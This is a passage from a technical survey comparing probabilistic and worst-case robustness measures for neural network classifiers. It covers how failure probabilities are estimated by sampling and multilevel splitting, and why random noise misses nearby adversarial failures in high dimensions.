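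Levene and Harris then plot θ, divided by the error without noise, against σ and call the result a robustness curve. Göpfert and colleagues use the same name for a plot of robust error against ε. An S-shaped function fits all of Levene and Harris's curves closely. The error grows slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off once noise dominates the predictions. The table shows results with noise in every numerical feature. In the overall index, 1 is the most robust.

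| Data set | Error without noise | σ at which θ is twice that error | Overall index |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cancer deaths by year | 10.19 (squared error) | 0.055 | 0.99 |
| Flu vaccination rates | 12.82 (squared error) | 0.073 | 0.66 |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 0.0203 (Brier) | 0.303 | 0.40 |
| Heart disease diagnosis | 0.1059 (Brier) | above 1 | 0.28 |
| MNIST | 0.0137 (Brier) | 0.153 | 0.17 |

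The index ranks the cancer-deaths network as the most robust of the five networks, although its error bound doubles at the lowest noise level. The heart-disease network ranks fourth, although its bound never doubles in the tested range. This happens because the index first rescales every curve to run from 0 to 1, which preserves where the error grows along the noise range but not how much it grows. Before rescaling, the fitted curve levels off at 242 times the noise-free error for cancer deaths and at 2.2 times for heart disease. The unscaled curves are therefore the ones to use for judging how much error noise adds. These ratios should be reported with the noise-free error, since twice MNIST's noise-free error is still only about a quarter of the heart-disease network's.

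A bound on the total error also gives little information about single inputs. If the measure used the plain error rate, the two models with 99% noise accuracy would get different bounds. The model in which every input fails 1% of the time makes at most 15 errors per 1,000 inputs in 95% of draws, while the model with ten permanent failures always makes exactly ten. The second model would get the better bound, even though repetition can correct only the first model's errors.

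### How many samples a failure probability needs

The direct way to estimate p(x) is to draw n random disturbances at x, count the number of failures k, and report k/n. When failures are rare, the typical relative error of this estimate is about 1/√(n·p(x)). Estimating a failure probability of 1% to within a tenth of its value therefore takes about 10,000 draws, and estimating a probability of one in a million to the same relative accuracy takes about 100 million.

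If no draw fails, the data still give an upper bound, by the same calculation as for unanimous votes in randomised smoothing. At 95% confidence, the bound is the p for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Draws without a failure | Upper bound on p(x) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 3 million | one in a million |
| 3 billion | one in a billion |

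It takes about three million draws to show that a single input fails less than once in a million draws. A computer that classifies 10,000 images a second would need five minutes for one input and about five weeks for a test set of 10,000 inputs.

Pooling the draws across images takes much less computation but proves less. Suppose 300 draws at each of 10,000 images, again three million in total, produce no failure. The average failure probability is then below one in a million at 95% confidence. The network could still fail on one of the images 1% of the time, since that alone would bring the average to one in a million, and 300 draws would miss those failures with a probability of 5%.

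### Multilevel splitting

In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) use adaptive multilevel splitting, a method from rare-event statistics, to estimate probabilities far too small for direct sampling. The method treats a chance of one in a million as six successive chances of one in ten, each of which is easy to measure.

The method needs a number that shows how close a point is to failing. For a classifier, Webb and colleagues use s, the highest score of any other label minus the score of the original prediction. It is negative while the prediction holds and reaches zero at the decision boundary. With the settings from their first experiment, the method works as follows:

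1. Draw 10,000 points from the noise distribution around x and compute s at each.
2. Find the value of s that only the top 10% of the points reach, and make it the current level. If this value is above zero, use zero.
3. Multiply the running estimate, which starts at 1, by the share of points at or above the level.
4. Delete the other points and refill the set to 10,000 with random copies of the survivors.
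5. Move each copy through 1,000 small random steps, refusing any step that would take it below the level or outside the norm ball. The copies spread out into a fresh sample of the disturbances that reach this level.
6. Go back to step 2, and finish when the level reaches zero. If the running estimate falls below a preset limit first, stop and report a probability of zero.

If the first five rounds each keep 10% of the points and 30% of the points in the sixth are at or above zero, the estimate is 0.1⁵ × 0.3, or three in a million. The points left at the end are failures, so a positive estimate always comes with inputs that anyone can check.

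Each round of splitting takes about 10 million passes through the network, because every random step needs one. For failure probabilities near one in a million, direct sampling needs about as many passes as splitting, so splitting is more efficient only for rarer failures. Making a failure ten times rarer adds one round to splitting but multiplies the number of passes direct sampling needs by ten. At one in a trillion, splitting needs about 120 million passes and direct sampling about 100 trillion.

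Webb and colleagues first tested splitting on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verifiers had already shown that the network can violate 172 of its 500 specified properties. Splitting found violations of all 172 and estimated a violation probability of zero for the other 328. Direct sampling with 10 billion draws missed the eight rarest violations. A typical run took about three seconds with splitting and about three minutes with direct sampling.

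On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, splitting estimates of the failure probability in L∞ balls around images agreed with direct sampling wherever failures were common enough for direct sampling to work. Each estimate for the CIFAR-100 network, which had about two million parameters, took 5 to 15 minutes. CIFAR-10 images needed more random steps per round than MNIST images for similarly accurate estimates, because they have about four times as many input values.

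The estimates can also show changes that a yes-or-no test would miss. Webb and colleagues tracked an MNIST network as it was trained to be provably robust at L∞ radii of up to 0.1. Failure probabilities also fell at radius 0.2, but at 0.3 they started to rise again after about 20 passes through the training data. The training method's own certificates couldn't show this, because computing them at the two larger radii needed more memory than the graphics processor had.

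A reported failure probability of zero does not prove that no failures exist. In the training experiment, the preset limit was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. A box half as wide as the norm ball along each of MNIST's 784 pixels fills only 2⁻⁷⁸⁴ of the ball, or about 10⁻²³⁶, so a failure region of that size would be far below the limit. Webb and colleagues say that when there is a capable adversary, the distance to the nearest failure may matter more than how common failures are.

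The method can also miss larger regions. It moves towards points where s is higher, so it may miss a pocket of failures surrounded by low values of s. Its theory assumes that s varies continuously over the random draws, which may not hold for a network that rounds its inputs. Rounding misleads gradient-based attacks too, so a failure probability near zero warrants the same suspicion as an attack that finds no adversarial examples.

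One of the later estimators Zhao lists uses gradients to choose better random steps. Another bounds the network's scores with linear functions, as verifiers do, and uses those bounds to derive a guaranteed limit on the failure probability.

### Between the average and the worst case

In 2021, Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, proposed a sliding scale between average and worst-case measures. For a loss ℓ and a random disturbance δ, the measure at one input is

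(E[ℓ(x + δ)^q])^(1/q).

Raising the loss to the power q before averaging gives large losses more weight, and taking the qth root of the average returns the result to the original scale. At q = 1, the measure is the ordinary average loss. As q grows, it approaches the largest loss that occurs with positive probability.

Robey and colleagues instead choose a tolerance τ and count an input as passing if the prediction is wrong for at most a share τ of the disturbances, that is, if p(x) ≤ τ. The score for a test set is the share of inputs that pass. This score is hard to train for directly because a small change to the network can switch an input abruptly from fail to pass. They therefore train on a smoother quantity, the conditional value at risk, which is the average loss over the worst share τ of the disturbances.

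The differences are clearest when the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. If the noise is uniform over the norm ball and failures fill a fraction v of its volume, then p(x) = v and Rice and colleagues' measure is v^(1/q).

| Measure | v = 2% | v = one in a million | A single failing point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss (q = 1) | 0.02 | 0.000001 | 0 |
| q = 2 | 0.14 | 0.001 | 0 |
| q = 20 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0 |
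| Average over the worst 1% | 1 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| 1% tolerance | fails | passes | passes |
| Worst case | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A single failing point has no volume, so random noise hits it with probability zero and only the worst-case test counts it. Such isolated points are rare in real networks because the scores vary continuously. If a wrong label has strictly the highest score at one point, it also has the highest score at all points close enough to it. The failure region therefore has volume, and a large enough q gives it nearly full weight. The formula covers the whole range up to the worst case, but random sampling can't estimate all of it. For the box that fills 2⁻⁷⁸⁴ of the ball, the measure reaches 0.5 only at q = 784, and no feasible number of random draws would land in the box.

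Robey and colleagues object that the value of q has no clear link to the resulting robustness. A tolerance τ is much easier to interpret, but it creates a sharp cut-off. With a tolerance of 1%, an input that fails in 0.9% of draws counts the same as one that never fails, and an input that fails in 1.1% counts the same as one that always fails. The choice of τ can therefore decide which model looks more robust. At a tolerance of 1%, all inputs pass in the model where each fails 1% of the time, and 99% pass in the model with ten permanent failures. At 0.5%, none pass in the first model and 99% still pass in the second.

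Sampling error also matters near the cut-off. Robey and colleagues drew 100 disturbances per image to measure noise accuracy. With that many draws, an image with a true failure probability of 2% has at most one failure about 40% of the time, and would then pass at a tolerance of 1%.

On CIFAR-10, the network trained with their method had 93.77% accuracy under noise, and 88.55% of the images passed at a tolerance of 1%. Under a PGD attack within the same 8/255, its accuracy was 0.71%. Nearly every image therefore had failures in its norm ball, but for most images they filled too little of the ball to exceed the 1% tolerance.

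Robey and colleagues also study the simple case of a linear classifier that separates two Gaussian classes under uniform noise in an L2 ball. They prove that, for any τ above zero, requiring robustness to all but a share τ of the disturbances lowers accuracy by an amount that shrinks towards zero as the number of input values grows, whereas the loss doesn't shrink when τ = 0. They see this as an advantage, because a classifier can be both accurate and probabilistically robust. It also means that, for inputs with many values, tolerating even a tiny share of failures is a far weaker requirement than tolerating none.

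### Failure probabilities in benign settings

Zhao argues that worst-case tests are often unnecessary where nobody is trying to make the network fail, and that a failure probability below an acceptable limit is enough. Webb and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises objects in the path of a self-driving vehicle. Knowing how often random disturbances cause an error helps the manufacturer decide whether the vehicle is safe to deploy, but proving that an error exists doesn't, because such a network will almost certainly have some failures near its inputs.

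This is a good argument if the noise in the test matches the disturbances that occur in use. A failure probability is defined only for a chosen noise distribution, and the choice can change the result a great deal. For one network in PRBench, average probabilistic robustness at radius 0.1 was 61.65% under uniform noise, 44.2% under Gaussian noise and 43.24% under Laplace noise, which produces large values more often than Gaussian noise.

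Researchers often choose the noise distribution for mathematical convenience. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) derive theirs from their choice of distance rather than from sensor measurements. Squared L2 distance leads to Gaussian noise, and L1 would lead to Laplace noise.

The measured failure probability can also depend on how a test handles noise that pushes pixels outside their allowed range, even when the noise type and radius are the same. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, so about half of all random changes to them would make them darker than black. Downing and Bultan, in *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks* (2025), reverse such changes for pixels exactly at a limit. For pixels near a limit, they compare two options. Rejecting every sample with an impossible value keeps the sampling uniform but discards many samples.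 Moving the impossible values to the limit discards none and found more failures in their tests, but it concentrates the samples at the limit.

A result for one distribution also gives almost no guarantee for another, even a milder one. Suppose engineers test a network on 784-pixel MNIST images with uniform noise of up to 0.11 per pixel, but the noise in use only reaches 0.10. The real disturbances all lie in a smaller box inside the tested one. This box fills only 1/1.1⁷⁸⁴ of the tested volume, so a failure inside it is about 3 × 10³² times as likely in use as in the test. The network could therefore have a measured failure probability of one in a million and still fail every time in use. Networks usually do better under weaker noise, but that is an empirical observation and doesn't follow from the measured probability.

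The case for using failure probabilities in benign settings is therefore strongest when engineers have measured the disturbance, as they can with the electronic noise of a particular camera. It is weaker for dirt, weather and unfamiliar lighting, whose distribution is seldom known and which can persist from one frame to the next. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness: A Conservative Risk Estimator under Unknown Perturbation Distributions* (2025) concerns the problem of unknown distributions.

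A proof that no input in the norm ball changes the prediction doesn't have this weakness, because it holds for every distribution confined to the ball, so it is useful even without an adversary. For most networks, though, no such proof is possible at the usual radii because failures exist. A worst-case test then gives the same result for an input that fails once in a hundred draws as for one that fails once in a trillion.

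## Why random noise misses nearby failures

A network can have a failure very close to an input and still classify nearly every noisy copy of that input correctly, even when the noise moves the input much further than the distance to the failure. The explanation is mostly geometric, and the geometric calculation is exact for a flat decision boundary and a good approximation for curved ones under known conditions.

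### A flat boundary

Take an input x with d values and a flat decision boundary at L2 distance r, with failures everywhere beyond it, so that ρ(f, x) = r. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value, and choose axes so that one of them points from x straight at the boundary. Gaussian noise has the same distribution in every direction, so its component along that axis is a normal random number with standard deviation σ. The other d − 1 components move the input parallel to the boundary and can't change the prediction. The noise therefore causes a failure only when this one component exceeds r:

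failure probability = Φ(−r/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the two-pixel image in the first section, r/σ was 0.08/0.05 = 1.6, which gives the 5.5% found there.

A flat boundary also reaches the lower bound that the randomised smoothing proof gives for the correct label's share of the votes. That share is p = Φ(r/σ) at x, and moving the input a distance s straight towards the boundary lowers it to Φ((r − s)/σ), which equals Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ).

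The number of input values d doesn't appear in the failure probability, but the noise typically has length about σ√d. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with a 1% failure probability at σ = 0.1. Since Φ(−2.33) is 0.01, the boundary is 2.33σ, or 0.23, away. In three dimensions, a typical noise vector has length 0.17 and doesn't reach the boundary. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, it has length 5.54. The nearest failure is then 24 times closer to the original image than a typical noisy image is, yet the network classifies 99% of the noisy images correctly.

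Random noise is spread over all d = 3,072 input dimensions, so only about 1/√d of its length, here 1/55, lies along the direction to the nearest decision boundary. Half of the time, that component points away from the boundary. An attack's perturbation lies entirely in the direction of the boundary.

An attack of length σ√d therefore succeeds whenever r is less than σ√d, while noise of the same length rarely causes a failure unless r is less than about 3σ. With σ = 0.1 and 3,072 values, an input between 0.3 and 5.5 from the boundary almost always passes the noise test but always fails under attack. Szegedy and colleagues' comparison of chosen changes with noise of the same size on MNIST fits this pattern.

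Fixing the typical noise length at 2r, twice the distance to the boundary, isolates the effect of dimension. Then σ = 2r/√d, and the failure probability is Φ(−√d/2).

| Input values d | Failure probability with typical noise length 2r |
|---|---|
| 2 | 24% |
| 10 | 6% |
| 100 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 784 (MNIST) | 8 × 10⁻⁴⁵ |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶⁹ |

No feasible number of random draws would find a failure with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶⁹. Even multilevel splitting would return zero with the limit of 10⁻¹⁰⁹ that Webb and colleagues used in their training experiment.

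### Random directions and random subspaces

One can pick a random direction and measure how far the input must move along it before the prediction changes, instead of fixing the noise and counting failures. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* how this distance relates to r.

If the boundary is flat and the shortest route to it has length r, a line at an angle θ to that route meets the boundary at distance r/cos θ. For a random line in d dimensions, cos θ is typically about 1/√d in size, so the distance is typically about √d·r. Half of random lines reach the boundary within about 1.5√d·r, but one in ten travels more than 8√d·r before reaching it.

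Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who can combine m random directions in any proportions but can't use any others. These combinations form a random m-dimensional subspace, and the attacker looks for the shortest failing change inside it. Fawzi and colleagues call this semi-random noise, because chance picks the subspace and the attacker picks the change. For a linear classifier, the length of that change lies, with high probability, between

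√ζ₁·√(d/m)·r and √ζ₂·√(d/m)·r.

The factors ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend on m and the required probability, but not on d. In an example that Fawzi and colleagues plot, both are between 0.8 and 1.3 once m reaches 250, which makes √(d/m)·r accurate to within about 15%.

The square root comes from projecting the shortest route onto the subspace. Projecting a vector onto a random m-dimensional subspace keeps about m/d of its squared length, or √(m/d) of its length. The attacker does best by moving along that projection, which makes the route longer by a factor of about √(d/m). The table applies this factor to the example with r = 0.23 and 3,072 input values.

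| Random directions the attacker can combine | Typical distance to the nearest failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13 |
| 31 (1% of d) | 2.3 |
| 768 (25% of d) | 0.47 |
| 3,072 (all) | 0.23 |

With m = 0.01d, the factor is 10, so an attacker who can use only 1% of the dimensions needs a change ten times as large as the shortest one, compared with about 55 times for a single random direction. On a large photograph, a change of that size may still be invisible. Resistance to random noise is therefore weak evidence of safety, even against someone with little control over the input. Fawzi and colleagues illustrate this by changing a network's prediction with faint copies of a few words spread over a photograph, although those patterns didn't form a truly random subspace.

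### What curvature changes

Neural network boundaries are curved, and even a slight curve can greatly change where a random line crosses them. Such a line runs almost parallel to the nearest part of the boundary, so it travels about √d·r sideways before reaching it. Over a sideways distance t, a boundary with radius of curvature R departs from a flat one by about t²/(2R). Substituting t = √d·r gives d·r²/(2R), which is small compared with r only if R is much larger than d·r/2.

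Fawzi and colleagues made this precise. At each point of the boundary, they take the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays entirely on one side of it. They do the same on the other side and keep the smaller radius. The smallest such radius anywhere on the boundary is R, and the curvature is κ = 1/R. It is zero for a flat boundary and 1/R for a sphere of radius R. The √(d/m) estimate still holds, with somewhat wider limits, if

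κ·r ≤ (0.2/ζ₂)·(m/d).

The condition is strict. Since ζ₂ is at least 1, it requires R to be at least 15,000 times r for a single random direction in 3,072 dimensions, and at least 500 times r for a search in 1% of the dimensions. It applies separately to the boundary between the predicted label and each other label that is near enough to matter. It doesn't apply at the corners where several of these boundaries meet, even though the curvature there can be infinite.

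Without the condition, the estimate can fail in either direction:

- **The boundary curves around the input.** If x is at the centre of a sphere of radius r and everything outside the sphere is a failure, every direction reaches a failure at distance r. Random directions are then as dangerous as the best attack, and the factor is 1 instead of √d.
- **The boundary curves away from the input.** Suppose the failures fill a ball of radius r whose nearest point is at distance r from x. A line through x hits the ball only if it passes within 30° of the ball's centre. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all random lines are within a few degrees of a right angle to that direction, so they miss the ball however far they go.

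This sufficient condition is so strict that it is difficult to check in a large network. Fawzi and colleagues instead inferred that boundaries curve little from two-dimensional slices through the input space and from how closely the distances they measured matched √(d/m)·r. Slices can mislead, however, because the boundary's appearance depends on the directions that span the slice. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) shows slices for the same network in which the boundary looks flat, sharply curved or far away. It looks far away when the two directions are random, for the same reason that random noise misses it.

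In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured curvature in the full input space. At every point they examined, the boundary curved toward the input in some directions and away from it in others. The boundary curved less in random subspaces than in those found by an attack, so the flat approximation is probably better for random noise than for a search among the most dangerous directions.

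### The cost of detecting a failure by sampling

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, give a simple bound on the chance that sampling detects a nearby boundary. Let the boundary be flat at distance r, and draw points uniformly from an L2 ball of radius s around x, with s at least r. The chance that one draw lands beyond the boundary is at most

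½(1 − r²/s²)^(d/2).

The bracketed term is less than 1, so for a fixed ratio of s to r the chance shrinks exponentially as d grows. If the sampling ball's radius is ten times the distance to the boundary, the chance is at most about one in ten million for a CIFAR-10 image and at most about 10⁻³²⁹ for an ImageNet input with 150,528 values.

These figures aren't predictions for trained networks. In the CIFAR-10 networks of Sutton and colleagues, random changes ten times as long as the attack's caused failures far more often than the bound allows. The networks' decision boundaries must have been curved, closer to the inputs than the attack had found, or both.

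Sutton and colleagues then ask whether a classifier can be accurate, easy to attack and stable under noise at the same time. In their model, each of two classes is spread over a ball of radius 1, and the centres of the balls are 2c apart. The classifier's boundary is flat and lies halfway between the centres. The balls overlap heavily when c is small, but in high dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to the plane through its centre that is parallel to the boundary. Almost every point is therefore on the correct side of the boundary and about c away from it.

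With c = 0.05, d = 10,000 and points spread evenly over each ball, their theorems give:

- an error rate of at most two in a million;
- a successful attack within distance 0.1 for all but two in a million points;
- a chance of at most 0.4% that a random change drawn from a ball of radius 0.5 causes an error.

Sutton and colleagues call this combination deterministic instability with probabilistic stability, or, in the terms used earlier, poor pointwise robustness with high probabilistic robustness. Only the number of dimensions in the model is unusual. The classifier is linear, and its boundary is the best one available without knowing more about the data.

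They also found a case in which sampling works in any number of dimensions. The two classes are the halves of a ball of radius 1 cut by a plane through its center. The classifier separates them perfectly, but there is no gap between them. As d grows, the chance that a random change causes an error doesn't fall towards zero. For changes drawn from a ball of radius 1, it approaches one in four.

The two models differ in how r, the distance from a typical point to the boundary, changes with dimension. In the half-ball model, r is only about 1/√d, so it shrinks at the same rate as the part of the noise that points at the boundary. Their ratio therefore stays the same, and so does the failure probability. In the earlier model, r stays near c while that part of the noise shrinks. Sutton and colleagues conclude that random sampling misses the vulnerability because of the gap between typical points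 and the boundary.

The exponential decline also depends on keeping the total length of the noise fixed, which means less noise per pixel as the number of pixels grows. If σ and r both stay the same, the failure probability is Φ(−r/σ) in any number of dimensions. Adding pixels to a camera while keeping the same noise in each therefore doesn't automatically make nearby failures harder to detect, although it does widen the gap between the length of the noise and the distance to the failure.

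Sutton and colleagues argue from their bound that methods which use random noise to detect or defend against attacks need exponentially many samples. This holds for searching for failures of the network itself, but it doesn't apply to the certificate from randomised smoothing, which doesn't depend on any sample hitting a rare failure.

### What errors in noise guarantee

So far, the distance to the boundary has determined the failure probability. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality instead goes from a failure probability to a distance, and it holds for failure regions of any shape. According to *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), Sudakov and Tsirelson first proved it in 1974.

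The inequality resembles an older fact about fences. Among all plots of land with the same area, a disc has the shortest edge, so extending it outwards by a metre adds the least area. For Gaussian noise, probability takes the place of area, and a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, takes the place of the disc. Among all failure regions that the noise hits with probability μ, the half-space gains the least probability when one extends it by a distance ε in every direction. In symbols, the share of noisy points within ε of a failure is at least

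Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ).

This share reaches one half when ε = −σΦ⁻¹(μ). If μ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy point to the nearest failure is therefore at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), which is also the distance to a flat boundary with failure probability μ.

When the error rate under noise is μ = 1% and σ = 0.1, at least half of all noisy points lie within 0.23 of a failure, and at least 99% lie within 0.47. No training method can push failures farther away than this without lowering the error rate under noise. The required error rate falls quickly as the distance grows. Ford and colleagues calculate that with σ = 0.6, keeping failures at a distance of 5 would need an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵.

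*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) proves a version of this result for Gaussian noise that is stronger in some directions than in others, and for distances measured in any ℓp norm with p ≥ 2.

The inequality is about noisy points, and the clean input x is not a typical one. With σ = 0.1 and 3,072 input values, almost all noisy points lie in a thin shell at a distance of about 5.54 from x. The noise practically never lands within 0.23 of x, so μ would barely change whether that small ball contained no failures or only failures.

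A 1% failure probability implies much less about x. All the failing draws lie at least ρ away from x, and only 1% of draws are longer than 5.71, so ρ can't exceed 5.71. Reducing that limit to 0.23 requires a flat or nearly flat boundary. Ford and colleagues therefore prove the claim in their title only for noisy images. For clean images, they rely on an empirical comparison with trained networks, in which most test images were near the flat-boundary prediction.

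### Extending the guarantee to clean inputs

If clean images were themselves spread out like random noise, they would be typical points, and the same kind of theorem would apply to them. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) uses the isoperimetric inequality in this way for images that a smooth generative model makes from Gaussian codes. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* uses a link between Gaussian noise and the cube of all images with pixel values from 0 to 1. For a class whose predicted region fills less than half of the cube, the share of images that the classifier either gets wrong or can be made to relabel by a change of L2 length ε is at least

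1 − U·e^(−πε²)/(2πε).

U is the highest density of the class, scaled so that an even spread over the whole cube has density 1. For a class spread this way and ε = 1, the bound is 99.3%.

But real images aren't spread evenly. If each of the 3,072 values in a class's images stayed within half of its range, the density U would be at least 2³⁰⁷². The bound would then be uninformative for distances below 26, which is far larger than any change people would overlook.

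*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption by shrinking the same high-resolution photographs to a range of sizes. As the resolution rose, each class occupied an exponentially smaller part of the input space, which undermines the assumption behind most of these theorems, yet attacks became easier. The paper leaves open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, likewise treats such theorems as a warning about geometry, not as a proof that robustness on real images is impossible.

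### Two cases in which the measures disagree

When the boundary is not nearly flat, neither measure determines the other. Two artificial classifiers show this, again with 3,072 input values and σ = 0.1, if we ignore the limits on pixel values.

The first network is correct everywhere except in a thin, flat slab near the input. The slab starts 0.01 away, is one millionth of a unit thick and extends without limit in all other directions. The network's pointwise robustness, ρ, is only 0.01, but noise lands in the slab in about four draws out of a million. A test with 1,000 draws would miss it 99.6% of the time. If the slab started at the same place but had unlimited thickness, ρ would be the same and 46% of draws would fail.

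The second classifier is correct at every point within distance 3 of the input and wrong everywhere else. Its pointwise robustness is 13 times that of the flat boundary in Ford and colleagues' example. But typical noise has length 5.54, and this length hardly varies, so practically every noisy input lies more than 3 from the original and is misclassified. At σ = 0.05, the typical length falls to 2.77, and fewer than one noisy input in a billion is misclassified.

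| Failure region | Pointwise robustness | Failure probability, σ = 0.1 | Failure probability, σ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin slab at 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0004% | 0.0008% |
| Everything beyond a flat boundary at 0.23 | 0.23 | 1% | 0.0002% |
| Everything further than 3 from the input | 3 | almost 100% | less than one in a billion |

Accuracy under noise ranks the three classifiers in the reverse order of pointwise robustness at σ = 0.1, but the two rankings agree at σ = 0.05. Halving σ makes a noisy sample slightly more likely to land in the slab, because more samples stay close to the input.

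The isoperimetric inequality holds in both cases. At σ = 0.1, half of the noisy points lie within about 0.07 of the slab. At σ = 0.05, a typical noisy point in the ball example is about 0.23 from a failure, while the clean input at the centre is 3 away.

Trained networks are unlikely to have boundaries this simple, but the second kind of disagreement occurs in practice. Ford and colleagues describe an adversarially trained MNIST network that resists small changes better than an ordinary network but is less accurate under Gaussian noise. They attribute this to a boundary that is far from flat.

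## How the measures compare on trained networks

How well accuracy under noise indicates a trained network's pointwise robustness depends on how flat the network's decision boundaries are. Fawzi, Sutton, Ford and their colleagues each measured both quantities on the same networks, and Sutton's and Ford's groups reached seemingly contradictory conclusions.

### Attacks restricted to random directions

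If an attacker can change an image only within a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space, the shortest change that alters the classifier's output should be about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one without that restriction. Fawzi and colleagues tested this estimate on four image classifiers. For each of 1,000 images, they searched for the shortest change that altered the output, first in the full space and then in a random subspace. They divided the second length by the first, then divided that ratio by √(d/m), so a result of 1 means the estimate is exact.

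| Network | m = d/4 | m = d/16 | m = d/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

The numbers after ± are standard deviations. The averages stay within 10% of the prediction, but values for individual MNIST images can be far from it at m = d/100, where the subspace has only about eight dimensions. This is consistent with the theorem, whose bounds widen as m shrinks.

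The search resembles DeepFool, which can overestimate distances badly. The ratio is still accurate if the search overestimates both lengths by the same factor, but the experiment can't show whether it does.

The test also doesn't cover ordinary noise, which changes the image in one random direction at a time. Even the smallest subspaces let the attacker combine about eight directions on MNIST and 1,500 on ImageNet. Fawzi and colleagues show one example for a single random direction, a photograph of a cauliflower that VGG-F labels an artichoke after the change. That change was clearly visible, while the best change combining ten random directions was much harder to see.

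### Searching for known failures with noise

Sutton and colleagues tested noise directly, by checking whether it could find failures near images that an attack had already fooled. They split CIFAR-10 into 45 two-class problems, such as aeroplanes against cats, and trained a separate network for each. The procedure for each correctly classified image was:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss and move the image in that one direction, trying 256 lengths up to an L2 distance of 5.
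2. Record the shortest length, ε, that changes the prediction.
3. Draw 2,000 random changes from an L2 ball of radius ε, and repeat with radii of 2ε, 5ε and 10ε. Count the image as a failure at a given radius if any of the 2,000 changes causes an error.

They did the same for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and for six classes of German traffic signs. For ImageNet, they used two existing networks and 20,480 images. The first row of the table gives the share of correctly classified test images that the attack fooled. The other rows give the share of those fooled images for which noise caused a failure.

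| | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs | ImageNet, ResNet50 | ImageNet, VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 89.96% | 53.01% | 77.00% | 94.2% | 97.07% |
| Noise up to 2ε | 0.17% | 0.09% | 0.36% | not measured | not measured |
| Noise up to 5ε | 2.57% | 13.35% | 5.1% | not measured | not measured |
| Noise up to 10ε | 40.57% | 57.43% | 36.07% | 2.5% | 1.4% |

The figures for the first three datasets are medians over a selection of class pairs. For CIFAR-10, the selection covers nine of the 45.

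The 40.57% is the share of fooled CIFAR-10 images that were misclassified in at least one of 2,000 noise draws, so it is not an error rate under noise. For the other 59% or so, the prediction stayed correct in all 2,000 draws. In two examples from Sutton and colleagues where noise at 10ε succeeded, it caused errors in only 4.15% and 0.2% of the draws.

As the previous section noted, noise of length 10ε causes more failures than a flat boundary at distance ε would allow. The attack may modestly overestimate the distance to the boundary, which could explain much of the excess. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise of that length has a standard deviation of about 0.18ε per value, so at least one of 2,000 draws would cross a flat boundary at ε for about one image in 30,000. If the boundary were at 0.6ε, this would happen for half of the images. An attack that tries only one direction could easily overestimate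 the distance by that much.

The low ImageNet figures don't show that those networks are more stable. An ImageNet input has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so noise of the same total length is seven times weaker per value. A flat boundary would have to be within about 0.09ε of the images for at least one of 2,000 noise draws at 10ε to cross it for half of them.

### Predicting distances from errors in noise

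Ford and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, using errors under noise to predict the distance to the boundary. For each image, they found the σ at which 1% of noisy copies cause an error. If the boundary were flat, it would be 2.33σ away. They compared this prediction with the distance to the closest error that PGD could find. Some later papers cite this work under Gilmer's name because the published version lists him first.

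They did this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, some trained normally and some trained on noisy images, and for one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Most results were close to the flat-boundary line. They conclude that adversarial examples are about as close as one should expect from the networks' errors in noise, so no strange property of the boundary is needed to explain them.

Each point in the plots is a median over 50 images, which hides much of the variation between images. For one photograph of a panda, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies at σ = 0.08 a miniature poodle. If the boundary were flat, the nearest "poodle" failure would be at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. When any wrong label counted as a failure, PGD found one at 0.024. The flat-boundary estimate was therefore roughly right for the poodle label, but about ten times too large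 for the nearest failure of any kind.

Ford and colleagues also attacked the noisy images, to which the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies. For each test image, they measured the median distance from 1,000 noisy copies to an error. For all five networks, this distance was close to the maximum the inequality allows at the measured error rate. Adversarial training increased the distance on CIFAR-10, but mainly because it also reduced errors in noise.

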